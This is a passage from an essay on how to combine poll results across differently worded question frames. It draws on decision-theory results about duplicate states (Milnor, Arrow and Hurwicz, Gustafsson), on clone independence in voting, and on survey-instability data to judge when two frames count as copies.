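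Using the same question and answer options in every frame removes this problem, and percentages at least have a common meaning as shares of respondents. Utility is harder to compare. Naik and Reck illustrate this with a model of people who give extra importance to present consumption. Each period of life is a frame from which to judge a lifetime plan, and there is also a period 0, before any consumption. The plan gets a bonus for what the person consumes in the period from which it is judged, so it gets no bonus when judged from period 0. With the usual scaling of utility, period 0 is therefore always the worst frame, and a planner who follows the rule always adopts its long-run view. Naik and Reck concede that this may be only an artefact of the assumption about utility levels.

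The worst-frame rule is simple to apply when money provides a common scale. If someone values an object at between $3 and $5, depending on the frame, the rule counts it as worth $3, the lower end of Bernheim's range. The rule would therefore rank it below an object that the person values at $4 in every frame.

### The Hurwicz rule and minimax regret

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. It gives a fixed weight α to an option's best case and the rest to its worst:

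score(x) = α × highest support + (1 − α) × lowest support

The charge scores 38 + 24α and the levy 45 + 5α, so the charge leads when α is above 7/19, or about 0.37. With α at one half, the charge scores 50 and the levy 47.5. An exact duplicate changes neither the best case nor the worst. But support in the traffic frame has no effect on either score, and somebody has to choose α. Near-copies of a policy's best frame now make its score drift upwards through sampling error, just as near-copies of its worst frame make it drift downwards.

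A preference for hedging conflicts with giving any weight to the best frame. Maskin sets out the argument, which comes from the mathematician John Milnor, who studied rules of this kind in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Suppose one policy has support of 40%, 40% and 60% in three frames, and another has 40%, 60% and 40%. If the order of the frames doesn't matter, they tie. A coin toss between them has expected support of 40%, 50% and 50%, and uncertainty aversion requires it to be at least as good as either policy. If only the best and worst scores count, then lowering the best score from 60 to 50 doesn't make a policy worse. Repeating the argument lowers the best score to 45, then 42.5, and eventually as close to 40 as we like. The Hurwicz rule with α at one half violates uncertainty aversion here, because it scores the two policies at 50 and the coin toss at 45.

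Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each policy with the best one available in the same frame. The regret is the gap between them, and the rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The charge trails the levy by 7 points in the cost frame and has no regret elsewhere. The levy trails by 12 points in the clean-air frame and 7 in the traffic frame. The largest regret is therefore 7 for the charge and 12 for the levy, so the rule chooses the charge. Because regret depends only on gaps within a frame, the 15-point rise from asking whether people would "accept" the measures would not change these figures. But Puppe and Schlag warn that the axioms behind the rule still assume some comparability between states.

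Exact duplicates don't affect regret either, though noisy near-copies tend to inflate the largest regret. The rule's main weakness is that adding a policy can change how the existing ones rank. Suppose the council also considers cheaper parking, with 60% support in the cost frame, 30% in the clean-air frame and 35% in the traffic frame. The charge's largest regret rises to 22 and the levy's to 15, while cheaper parking's is 32. The levy now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of the charge or the levy has changed and the new proposal comes last. A pollster who adopted minimax regret to prevent manipulation through added frames would therefore have to guard against manipulation through added policies.

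## Whether any rule can ignore duplicates

The worst-frame rule, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret give the same rankings when a frame is duplicated exactly, but each has some awkward feature. Decision theorists have shown that any rule that ignores duplicates must violate some other condition that most people would expect a sensible rule to meet.

Their results concern choice under ignorance, where someone must pick an act without knowing the state of the world or the probabilities of the possible states. In a poll, frames correspond to states, policies to acts, and support to payoffs. The analogy is closest if one frame is right and the pollster has no idea which. But the proofs use only the table of figures, so they also apply to a pollster who thinks no frame is right and just wants a rule for turning the table into a ranking.

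### Milnor's conditions

Milnor compared rules by the conditions they satisfy. One of these, which he called column duplication, is duplication invariance. It requires the ranking of the rows to stay the same when we copy a column of the table. Five of his other conditions matter here.

- Ordering: the rule ranks all the policies, without cycles.
- Symmetry: the names of the frames don't matter, so two policies tie if they have the same figures in a different order.
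- Weak dominance: a policy with more support than another in every frame ranks higher.
- Expansion consistency (Milnor's "row adjunction"): adding a policy doesn't change how the existing ones rank.
- Column linearity: adding the same number of points to every policy's support in one frame doesn't change the ranking.

Equal weights satisfy these five but fail duplication invariance. The worst-frame and Hurwicz rules satisfy duplication invariance but fail column linearity. This is why asking whether people would "accept" the two measures in the cost frame could reverse the worst-frame ranking, even though it raised both figures by the same 15 points. Minimax regret satisfies column linearity and duplication invariance but fails expansion consistency, which is why adding cheaper parking to the list reversed the ranking of the charge and the levy.

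No rule can satisfy all six conditions. Milnor proved, as Maskin reports, that equal weights are the only rule that meets the five on the list, and a case with two frames shows why. Suppose one policy has support of 60% and 40%, and another has 45% and 55%, so both average 50%. Adding 5 points to both policies in the second frame gives the first policy 60% and 45% and the second 45% and 60%, so they tie by symmetry. By column linearity, they must also have tied before the change. The same argument works for any two policies with equal averages. If the first policy has a higher average, we can raise the second policy's support by the same amount in both frames until the averages match. The raised version ties with the first policy and, by weak dominance, beats the original second policy, so the first policy must beat the original second policy too.

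This leads to a rule that is sensitive to duplicates, even though duplicates appear nowhere in the proof. Anyone who wants duplication invariance has to drop one of the five conditions.

### Why only the lowest and highest figures count

Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, kept duplication invariance and dropped column linearity. They wanted to describe complete ignorance, in which no information distinguishes any state from the others, without presupposing the fixed list of states that the standard theory of subjective probability assumes. Pollsters are in a similar position, since nobody has a definitive list of frames.

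Arrow and Hurwicz require symmetry, duplication invariance, and consistent choices when the list of policies grows or shrinks. They also require a mild form of dominance, under which a policy with at least as much support as another in every frame must rank at least as high. They prove that a rule meeting these conditions can depend only on each policy's lowest and highest support. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz had a clumsier version of the result by the end of 1951, and Arrow seems to have helped him tidy it up.

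The main step needs only three frames. Let a and b be levels of support, with a lower than b, and write (a, a, b) for a policy with support a in the first two frames and b in the third.

1. Compare (a, a, b) with (b, b, a). The first two frames are duplicates as far as these policies are concerned, so we can merge them. That leaves (a, b) and (b, a), which tie by symmetry. By duplication invariance, the original policies tie as well.
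2. Compare (b, b, a) with (a, b, b). They have the same figures in a different order, so they tie by symmetry.
3. It follows that (a, a, b) ties with (a, b, b).

It therefore makes no difference whether one frame or two favour the policy. For any figure m between a and b, the policy (a, m, b) must rank at least as high as (a, a, b) and no higher than (a, b, b). Those two tie, so (a, m, b) ties with both, and its middle figure has no effect.

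The result looks stranger with longer lists of frames. Suppose one policy has 62% support in one frame and 38% in the other 99, while another has 62% in 99 frames and 38% in one. We can arrange the frames so that both policies have 38% in the first and 62% in the last. The 98 frames in between are then duplicates of one another, and merging them gives the three-frame case, in which the two policies tie.

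In the invented city, the traffic frame drops out, leaving the charge with 38 and 62 and the levy with 45 and 50. Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions don't determine which should win, because the charge has both the lower minimum and the higher maximum. In Maskin's account of Milnor's results, adding continuity and requiring that the scale of measurement not matter gives the Hurwicz rule. Also requiring a preference for hedging leaves only the worst-frame rule.

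*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) reaches the same conclusion without a list of states. The decision-maker knows only the set of consequences that each act could have. In the city's case, this would be like knowing that support for the charge was 38, 56 and 62%, but not which frame produced which figure. Duplicates then disappear because a set contains each figure only once.

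Most of the argument relies on one of their two axioms, which says that if every figure in one set is at least as high as every figure in another, adding the same new figure to both must leave the first set at least as good as the second. For example, {38, 56} and {38} meet this condition, so adding 62 to each ranks {38, 56, 62} at least as high as {38, 62}. The sets {62} and {56, 62} also meet it, so adding 38 to each ranks {38, 62} at least as high as {38, 56, 62}. The two sets therefore tie, so including the 56 doesn't affect the ranking.

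Someone who averages would reject the second step, even though the axiom sounds harmless. Adding 38 lowers the average of {62} from 62 to 50, but it lowers the average of {56, 62} only from 59 to 52, because each figure counts for less in a larger set. The axiom rules out this effect by assumption.

### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Gustafsson adds a condition called strong dominance, which requires one policy to rank above another if it has at least as much support in every frame and more in at least one. The reasoning is that such a policy has an advantage and no disadvantage. The tie between (a, b, b) and (a, a, b) in the three-frame proof above violates this condition, because (a, b, b) does better in the second frame and no worse in the others. The blog post on Hurwicz's criterion independently notes the same conflict.

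Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy strong dominance, symmetry, duplication invariance, expansion consistency and transitivity (if x is at least as good as y, and y as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). The first two of his six small choice situations are the earlier example in which splitting a state reverses the ranking under equal weights. The other four prove the theorem. The table shows these four, listing each option's payoffs in successive frames.

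| Situation | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | | Options 1 and 2 tie, by symmetry |
| Four | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | | They still tie, by duplication invariance |
| Five | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | They still tie, by expansion consistency |
| Six | | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | Options 2 and 3 tie, by symmetry |

By expansion consistency, options 2 and 3 must also tie in Situation Five, which is Situation Six with option 1 added. Options 1 and 3 then both tie with option 2, so by transitivity they tie with each other. But option 3 is better than option 1 in the second frame and equal to it in the other two, so strong dominance ranks option 3 higher.

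The 1s and 2s could be any two levels of support, such as 38% and 62%. The proof uses only their order, so changing the scale wouldn't avoid the contradiction.

Gustafsson concludes that the usual objection to equal weights, that they are sensitive to duplicates, rules out too much. It would also rule out every rule that meets the other four conditions, all of which he finds plausible. He identifies which condition each of the main rivals breaks.

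| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Duplication invariance |
| Leximin (lexicographic maximin) | Duplication invariance |
| Worst-frame rule | Strong dominance |
| Hurwicz rule | Strong dominance |
| Minimax regret | Strong dominance and expansion consistency |
| Protective criterion | Transitivity |

Minimax regret violates strong dominance only when there are at least three policies. Suppose the council considers the charge, cheaper parking, and a clumsier version of the charge. The clumsier version has 50% support in the traffic frame instead of 56%, but is otherwise identical. Both versions trail cheaper parking by 22 points in the cost frame. That is the largest regret for each, so they tie, although the original charge is plainly better.

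The protective criterion, which Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied in 1988, leaves out the frames in which two options score the same and compares their lowest scores in the rest. In Situation Five, options 1 and 3 differ only in the second frame, so option 3 wins, as strong dominance requires. But option 2 ties with both, so the ranking is not transitive.

### How much sensitivity is unavoidable

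Gustafsson's argument works only against someone who accepts strong dominance. He is answering Binmore's objection to equal weights, but Binmore lists only weak dominance among his indispensable conditions, and the worst-frame and Hurwicz rules satisfy everything on that list. Binmore could therefore keep his objection by rejecting strong dominance. That seems hard to accept in the city example, where a council would have to call two measures equally good even if one had more support in the traffic frame and the same support in every other frame.

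Under the theorem, a rule either satisfies duplication invariance or breaks it, so the theorem doesn't distinguish a rule that copies occasionally affect from one that is easy to manipulate by adding copies. With equal weights, repeating frames can bring the result close to any weighting of the original list. Leximin, by contrast, is sensitive to copies only when the policies share some figures.

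Maskin makes this precise with a weaker form of duplication invariance, which applies only when no two policies share a score, even across different frames. Leximin satisfies both this condition and strong dominance. When no scores coincide, the policies have different lowest scores, so leximin ranks them by those alone, and duplicating a frame doesn't change any policy's lowest score. The charge and the levy have no scores in common, so the levy would stay ahead under leximin if any of the three frames were duplicated.

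Maskin also shows that few rules can do this. He adds ordering, symmetry and two other conditions: removing frames in which all the policies tie doesn't change the ranking, and only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them. The only rules left are leximin and its optimistic counterpart, which starts from the highest scores. Leximin and the worst-frame rule both ignore the size of the gaps, which is a serious limitation.

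A less pessimistic rule could weight each policy's figures by rank. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) proposes ordering them from lowest to highest and giving each position a fixed weight. Putting all the weight on the lowest position gives the worst-frame rule, splitting it between the lowest and the highest gives the Hurwicz rule, and spreading it evenly over every position gives equal weights. The rule satisfies strong dominance as long as every position has some weight.

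Weights based on rank are sensitive to duplicates, and can be more sensitive than equal weights. Suppose the city's pollster uses weights in the ratio 3:2:1, with the largest weight on the lowest figure. The charge then scores 48.0 and the levy 47.2. If we add an exact duplicate of the cost frame and use the ratio 4:3:2:1 for the longer list, the charge scores 44.0 and the levy 46.3. One exact duplicate is enough to put the levy ahead, whereas it takes two with equal weights.

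The post also gives axioms for this family of rules, but as stated they are too strong. Under one of them, Summation, if two pairs of policies tie, their sums tie too. By symmetry, a policy with 30% and 20% support in two frames ties with one that has 20% and 30%. Adding 30 and 20 to both gives 60 and 40 for the first and 50 and 50 for the second, so these must tie as well. Only equal weights on the lower and higher figures produce that tie. The proof appears to need Summation only for policies whose levels of support put the frames in the same order, and restricting the axiom to those cases would allow the other rules.

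Anyone who keeps Gustafsson's other four conditions has to accept some sensitivity to duplicates, but his theorem doesn't show that it has to be as great as it is under equal weights.

### Giving up strong dominance

A pollster who insists on duplication invariance could give up strong dominance instead, but would also have to give up column linearity, as the worst-frame rule does, or expansion consistency, as minimax regret does. This is because Milnor's result rules out combining even weak dominance with all five of his other conditions.

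A council that only needs to choose one policy can reduce the problem by applying the worst-frame rule and, if several policies tie for first place, dropping any that another policy dominates. If only options 1 and 2 from Gustafsson's table are available, both remain. Adding option 3 eliminates option 1 but not option 2. The new option has broken the tie between the other two, so the procedure still violates expansion consistency, but only among policies that share the highest minimum. This is a small flaw for a council that wants a guaranteed level of support, but the procedure doesn't help much in measuring overall public support, because most of the figures in a long list of frames still don't affect the result unless there is a tie.

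### Deciding which frames are distinct

Duplicates would do no harm if we had a principled way to merge them before applying any rule. One candidate is Gustafsson's test, which counts two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. He treats two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them.

Comparing frames only on the available options, rather than on all possible ones, would break expansion consistency. In Situation Four, the second and third frames would count as one, because options 1 and 2 each get the same figure in both. In Situation Five they would count as two, because option 3 gets a 2 in one and a 1 in the other. With equal weights, options 1 and 2 would tie in Situation Four, but option 2 would lead in Situation Five, although the only change is that option 3 has become available.

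If the test covers every possible option, the two frames are distinct from the start, since somebody could have proposed option 3. Going from Situation Three to Situation Four then adds a new frame instead of a duplicate, so the tie need not continue and the contradiction disappears. A pollster could merge every set of frames that no possible policy would separate, then weight the resulting frames equally. This procedure meets all of Gustafsson's conditions if duplicates are defined this way.

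Gustafsson expects that the test would hardly ever merge any frames. "A new tax on commuters" and "one more bill for getting to work" produce almost the same support for the charge and the levy. But a proposal to replace a fuel tax with a road toll could easily get different support under the two wordings, and one such proposal is enough to make them distinct.

The opponent of the charge could therefore keep adding cost wordings, each of which would pass the test and receive a full share of the weight. The test is also very sensitive to small differences. Two wordings that get identical support for every possible policy get one share between them, but if support for a single policy differs by a tenth of a point, they get one share each.

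Another suggestion is to weight each distinct outcome of a policy equally, instead of each frame. Gustafsson rejects this because options 1 and 3 in Situation Five would then tie. Both have the outcomes 1 and 2, and the number of frames producing each would no longer matter.

### Giving up symmetry

Symmetry is important in all these proofs. Puppe and Schlag point out that it is the only condition behind the worst-frame rule that compares outcomes in different states. Without it, the other conditions would allow a pollster to consider only one favourite frame.

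Gustafsson argues that symmetry doesn't simply assume equal weights, since the worst-frame rule, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret also satisfy it. He adds that treating two states as equally likely in one situation doesn't commit anyone to doing so in every situation. This is a good defence of symmetry in Situation Three, where there are two frames and no reason to favour either.

Situation Six is harder to defend. The second and third frames there came from splitting one frame in two, and symmetry lets us swap the first frame with one of the halves. Someone who remembers the split has a reason not to treat them alike. Suppose the first frame keeps half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. In Situation Four, options 1 and 2 both score 1.5, so they tie, as they did before the split. In Situation Six, option 2 still scores 1.5 but option 3 scores

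½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75

Option 3 therefore beats option 2. It also beats option 1, as strong dominance requires, so there is no contradiction. A weighted average satisfies all of Gustafsson's conditions except symmetry if every frame has some weight and copies divide the weight of the original.

If the weights are probabilities, it doesn't break his version of symmetry, which applies only when neither state is more probable than the other. The theorem is about people who have no probabilities, so it doesn't cover Naik and Reck's planner, who weights each frame by the chance that it is the right one. Frequency weights also avoid the contradiction, because splitting a frame splits its share of the texts, but they remain open to flooding.

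A pollster without such weights can still use information about which frames resemble each other, but the figures alone may not provide it. In Situation Six, support for option 3 differs between the second and third frames, so the table does not show that these two are more closely related to each other than to the first. That evidence has to come from the wording of the questions or from support for other policies under the same frames.

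Arrow and Hurwicz exclude this kind of evidence because, under complete ignorance, nothing distinguishes one state from another. Pollsters usually know more than that, since they can read the questions and see that "a new tax on commuters" is closer to the cost frame than to the clean-air frame. Symmetry is hard to justify when only some frames on a list are near-copies, so it seems the best condition to give up. But the pollster then has to decide how alike two frames must be before they share a weight, and people on each side of the dispute will have a stake in that decision.

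## The clone criterion in voting, and what counts as a duplicate frame

Voting theorists have an exact definition of a copied candidate, which may help a pollster decide when two frames are copies. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, calls a group of two or more candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two members or tied with any member. The group can't include every candidate, and voters may rank the clones among themselves in any order.

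A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes whether one of the group of clones wins or whether any particular candidate outside the group wins. The removal may change which clone wins.

### Two ways a copied candidate can change an election

Under plurality voting, each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, so similar candidates can split their supporters' votes. Tideman exploited this when he was 12 and stood for class treasurer against Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won a two-way contest by 23 to 13.

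*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2025) gives a more serious example. In 1934, Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary for governor of Oregon to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won the general election with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923, although Zimmerman and Dunne together had 61% of these votes. Nobody knows whether the two Republicans were clones in Tideman's sense, because voters only marked a first choice. If Dunne had withdrawn and all his supporters had voted for Zimmerman or Martin, Zimmerman would have needed about 62% of them to win.

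Copies have the opposite effect under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for each candidate a voter ranks below them. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A wins by 3 points to 2. If we add B′, a copy that every voter ranks just below B, then B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and B′ gets 2, so B wins.

| Candidate | Points from three voters (A, B, B′) | Points from two voters (B, B′, A) | Total |
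|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| B′ | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B gains a point from every voter for beating its copy, while A gains a point only from the three voters who prefer it to both.

### Which voting rules pass

Only two of the 13 existing rules that Tideman examined were independent of clones. One is the alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. If Tideman's class had used it, Charlotte would have been eliminated first and, on the same assumption about second choices, her 11 votes would have gone to Michelle. The other rule, GOCHA, finds the smallest groups of candidates in which no member loses head to head to anyone outside the group, but it declares a tie whenever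 the leading candidates beat one another in a circle.

Freeman, Brill and Conitzer show in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* that any rule that awards points by position in the ranking fails the clone criterion, as plurality and Borda do, unless it gives every position the same points. Among rules that repeatedly eliminate the lowest scorer, only the alternative vote satisfies the criterion under their conditions.

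Tideman wanted a clone-proof rule that would also elect any candidate who beat all the others head to head, so he devised ranked pairs. It accepts the head-to-head results one by one, starting with the largest majority, and skips any result that contradicts those already accepted. Clones could still affect the outcome when there were certain ties, but Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, found a tie-breaking method that makes the rule fully independent of clones.

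A poll that asks about each policy separately is closer to approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Tideman notes that approval voting isn't affected by "perfect clones", which are candidates so alike that no voter distinguishes between them. Anyone who approves of one can be expected to approve of the rest. If the council proposed a second parking levy identical to the first, residents would presumably give both the same support, and the congestion charge's average wouldn't change. The cross-frame average therefore isn't affected by perfect copies of policies, whatever the weights, but pollsters still need protection against copies of frames.

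### Frames as voters

In a cross-frame average, the policies are the candidates and the frames are the voters. A duplicated frame is therefore like a second voter who submits an identical ballot. Voting rules normally count both ballots in full, and equal weights treat duplicated frames the same way.

Duplicating a frame is closer to false-name manipulation, in which one person takes part several times under different identities, so independence of clones is the wrong criterion to borrow. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing this. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) reviews work on auctions, rating systems and elections in anonymous settings such as the internet, and describes some of the results as very negative.

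Suppose a rule for choosing between the charge and the levy treats all voters alike and both measures alike. With one voter on each side, the result is a tie. If the charge's supporter then votes another 98 times and the rule is false-name-proof, the charge mustn't gain. If extra votes also never hurt the side they support, the levy mustn't gain either, so the result is still a tie. But under this rule, 99 votes from one person are indistinguishable from the votes of 99 different people, so a genuine 99-to-1 majority must also produce a tie. Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions, which include duplication invariance, have much the same effect on frames.

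Elections mostly avoid the difficulty by checking voters' identities. Officials can establish that two ballots came from the same person without knowing how that person voted, and can count two like-minded strangers separately. Frames allow no such check, so a pollster who wants to know whether two frames are really one has to compare their content or how people answer them. However, while a false name can conceal a voter's identity, anyone can read both questions.

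### Whether a copied frame should count

The argument against giving copies extra weight has two premises. The first is that a frame has no claim to a vote, whereas two like-minded people given half a vote each could both complain of unfair treatment. The second is that a copy adds no new consideration. If rewording the cost frame gives residents nothing new to think about, it can't strengthen the case for counting cost.

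Random assignment answers a possible objection to the first premise, which is that the people who answer under a frame do have a claim. Suppose the pollster asks four groups of 1,000 people, and two of the groups get cost wordings that share a third of the weight. Each person in those two groups then has half as much influence as each person in the others. This would be unfair if people had chosen their own groups. But the pollster assigned them at random, so everyone had the same chance of answering each question, and each group represents the whole city.

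The objection is stronger if different groups use different wordings. Perhaps shift workers talk about "one more bill for getting to work" while office workers talk about "a new tax on commuters". Merging the two could then reduce one group's influence. But the pollster could ask each group in its own words and weight the answers by the group's share of the population. This would represent shift workers much more directly than giving their wording extra weight among all respondents.

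The first reason to doubt the second premise is that a copy can improve the measurement even if it adds no new consideration. Every wording has quirks, so two versions of the cost frame should give a better estimate of how people respond to cost than one would. That is a good reason to average the two versions, but it doesn't justify giving cost more weight. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature twice knows it more accurately, but has no reason to consider it twice as important as blood pressure.

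The other is that the number of considerations may matter in people's own thinking. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that a survey answer averages whatever considerations come to mind. According to a summary titled *Zaller and Feldman a simple theory of the survey response*, they asked people what crossed their minds as they answered, and coded each thought. If residents had five separate worries about cost for every hope about clean air, cost would have more influence on their opinions. But those worries would exist whether or not an opponent added another question to the pollster's list. A pollster persuaded by this could set the weights by counting residents' thoughts, but would still have no reason to count wordings.

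Both premises therefore seem right for exact duplicates. The second premise becomes less certain as the wordings differ more, because "tax" might make people think about how the city will spend the money, while "bill" might not.

### MacAskill's measure over options

Philosophers have tried sharing weight between copies in a related problem, how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), treat each theory as a voter whose vote counts in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be right. They borrow voting theory's Twin Condition, which requires that adding a voter with exactly the same preferences as an existing one not make the outcome worse in the new voter's opinion.

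Clone-proof rules can fail this test. Here is one of their examples, with probabilities converted into 16 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | D, A, C, B |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
| 1 | C, D, B, A |

In the test case, the Simpson–Kramer method picks D, the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. If four more voters join who agree with the single voter in the last row, the method switches to B, although all four prefer D to B. Ranked pairs makes the same switch. Even a rule designed to ignore copied candidates can therefore give copied voters a result they like less, which is another reason for pollsters not to adopt such a rule. A weighted average meets the Twin Condition, because extra weight on a frame can only help the policies that do relatively well in it.

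In an interview, *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill says he prefers the Borda rule because it satisfies the equivalent condition for moral theories. His interviewer points out that Borda is sensitive to how the options are divided, which is much like its sensitivity to clones. MacAskill responds by modifying the rule with a measure over the set of all possible options. The measure gives each option a size, and copies share the size of the option they came from.

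A version of Borda that allows ties, which Tideman attributes to Duncan Black, shows how this could work. A voter gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below it and takes one away for each ranked above it. Suppose seven voters rank A, B, C and four rank B, C, A. B wins by 8 points to 6. If we add a copy of A that every voter ranks equal to A, then A and its copy have 6 points each and B has 5. But if A and its copy each have a size of one half, and voters add up sizes instead of counting candidates, B wins by 8 to 6 again.

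The measure works here because nobody distinguishes between A and its copy. It doesn't fully solve the earlier example with five voters, where everyone ranked B′ just below B. If B and B′ each have a size of one half, A scores 1 and B scores 1.5, so B still wins because of the copy. A would win only if B′ had less than 40% of the size that B and B′ share. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, also objects to Borda's sensitivity to clones and to options that everyone considers inferior to another. He proposes letting the weights depend on how voters rank the options, which could give a copy like B′ very little weight.

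Frames are simpler than candidates in this respect, because an average doesn't rank them against each other, so a frame can't gain by beating its own copy. If exact duplicates share one weight, the average doesn't change, just as it doesn't change under frequency weights when a pollster splits a frame. But someone still has to decide which frames are copies and how much weight they share.

### Same answers, same wording or same reason

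Tideman's definition relies entirely on how people vote. Voters who always rank two candidates next to each other may see them as very similar, but the rankings don't prove it. With only one voter and at least three candidates, any two neighbours in the ranking are clones. The equivalent test for frames is whether two of them get the same support for every policy. Two frames can also pass this test by accident, especially if the pollster asks about only one or two policies.

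A second test is to compare the frames' wording, which a pollster can do by computer before surveying anyone. The third is to check whether two frames give people the same reason to support or oppose a policy. These tests often give different results.

| Pair of wordings | Same answers? | Same wording? | Same reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A new tax on commuters" and "one more bill for getting to work" (invented) | Almost: 1 point apart | No | Yes |
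| "Forbid" and "not allow" | No: more than 20 points apart | Almost | Yes |
| "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" | No: about 40 points apart | Almost | Disputed |
| The traffic frame and a road-safety frame with the same support (invented) | Yes | No | No |

Comparing wording works worst. The two invented cost wordings have no words in common but make the same point. In the experiments on communist speakers that Bartels described, "forbid" and "not allow" got very different answers, although they mean almost the same thing. Adding the single word "not" to "the charge will shorten journeys" reverses the argument. Comparing wording can help find likely copies on a long list, but a person should then read them.

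Judging by answers would treat "forbid" and "not allow" as two frames and give each its own share of the weight. That seems wrong if the list is meant to cover different considerations, since both verbs raise the same ones. The test of reasons would give them a single share, which the pollster would still have to divide. If support for a ban is 46% under one verb and 23% under the other, the combined figure could be anywhere between the two, and an even split gives 34.5%. Bartels could find no sensible way to say which verb revealed the true opinion, which is some justification for an even split.

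The wordings about spending on the poor are harder to classify. If "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" refer to the same programmes, as Bartels thinks, they might still bring different reasons to mind, because "welfare" could make people think of recipients they consider undeserving. If Druckman is right that the terms don't mean the same thing, the pollster may be asking about two policies, and shouldn't average the answers.

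A smaller gap can raise the same question. *SurveyMan* (2014) cites a 2005 survey in which 51% of people favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Someone who believes suicide is wrong might say that only the second wording mentions the decisive reason, while someone else might say that wording describes the same act in a more hostile way.

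The road-safety frame is the opposite case. It might get the same support as the traffic frame, 56% for the charge and 49% for the levy, while appealing to people who worry about their children crossing the road. If the pollster gives it its own quarter of the weight, the charge averages 53% and the levy 48.25%. Merging it with the traffic frame restores the original 52% and 48%. Under the probability interpretation, the road-safety frame should keep its own weight because it appeals to a different consideration.

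The test of reasons therefore fits the argument against counting copies better than the other two tests, but it is also the easiest to dispute. Some cases are obvious. Freeman and colleagues describe a robot that can cross a stream in rain boots or walk to a bridge. Starting with the left boot or the right boot makes two technically different plans, but nobody choosing between the boots and the bridge would care. It is much less obvious whether what drivers pay and what employers pay are one reason or two. The pollster could ask several readers to sort the frames before seeing any results, so that they can't choose the grouping that favours their side, but the readers could still disagree about how broad a reason should be.

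### Allowing for people who change their answers

The test of answers needs to allow for chance, because people often answer the same question differently when they see it twice. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured this in 53 surveys, mostly by asking people to choose between two political candidates described by lists of characteristics. Respondents saw the same choice again after a few similar ones, and on average 23.0% changed their answer. Random answers would have given a figure of 50%.

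People are unlikely to have changed their minds between the two questions, which were only moments apart. Memory doesn't seem to have made their answers artificially consistent either, since none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with the same design mentioned seeing a repeated question. Jenke and King also looked at a 1948 panel survey that asked people about voting in interviews a month apart, and estimate that between 11% and 33% changed their answer. They attribute much of this to randomness in how people make decisions, and less to badly written questions or to people having no real preferences.

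Some people change their answer when they are asked the same question twice, so a test that required 90% of individuals to answer two wordings the same way would often reject even identical wordings. It is better to compare two groups. One answers the cost wording twice, with other questions in between, and the second answers the cost wording and then "a new tax on commuters". Suppose each group has 1,000 people and 23% of the first change their answer. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so if 24% of the second group change theirs, the new wording has made no detectable difference, but if 35% do, it almost certainly has.

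The allowance has to be estimated from the same question and similar respondents. When Jenke and King compared different kinds of question, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, 26% changed their choice between candidates, and 53% changed their position on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation. People who spent only about two seconds on a choice answered almost at random, while those who spent ten seconds or more changed their answer about 22% of the time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), where participants repeatedly compared patients, average stability on the paper's own measure was 96% in one study and 93% in another. An allowance of 23% would be much too large for questions like those.

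The difference between two poll results is much smaller than 23 points, because most of the changes in people's answers cancel out. If 125 people in 1,000 stop supporting the charge and 105 start, 23% have changed their answer but support has fallen by only 2 points. Jenke and King make a related distinction when they suggest that adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion could greatly increase opposition without making people less consistent when they answer the new question twice.

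Most wording experiments ask each person only once, so the pollster has to compare results from separate groups. If two groups of 1,000 people answer the same question, their results will usually be within about 4 points of each other. The gap between "forbid" and "not allow" is far larger than that. The 7-point gap on assisted dying would be slightly larger than chance usually produces if about 500 people had answered each version.

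Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence than finding one. To detect the 2-point gap between the cost frame and "a new tax on commuters" four times out of five, the pollster would need about 9,100 people for each wording. With only 50 people per wording, even the cost and traffic frames, which are 18 points apart, could pass as duplicates, so someone who wanted to merge two frames could do it by running a small poll.

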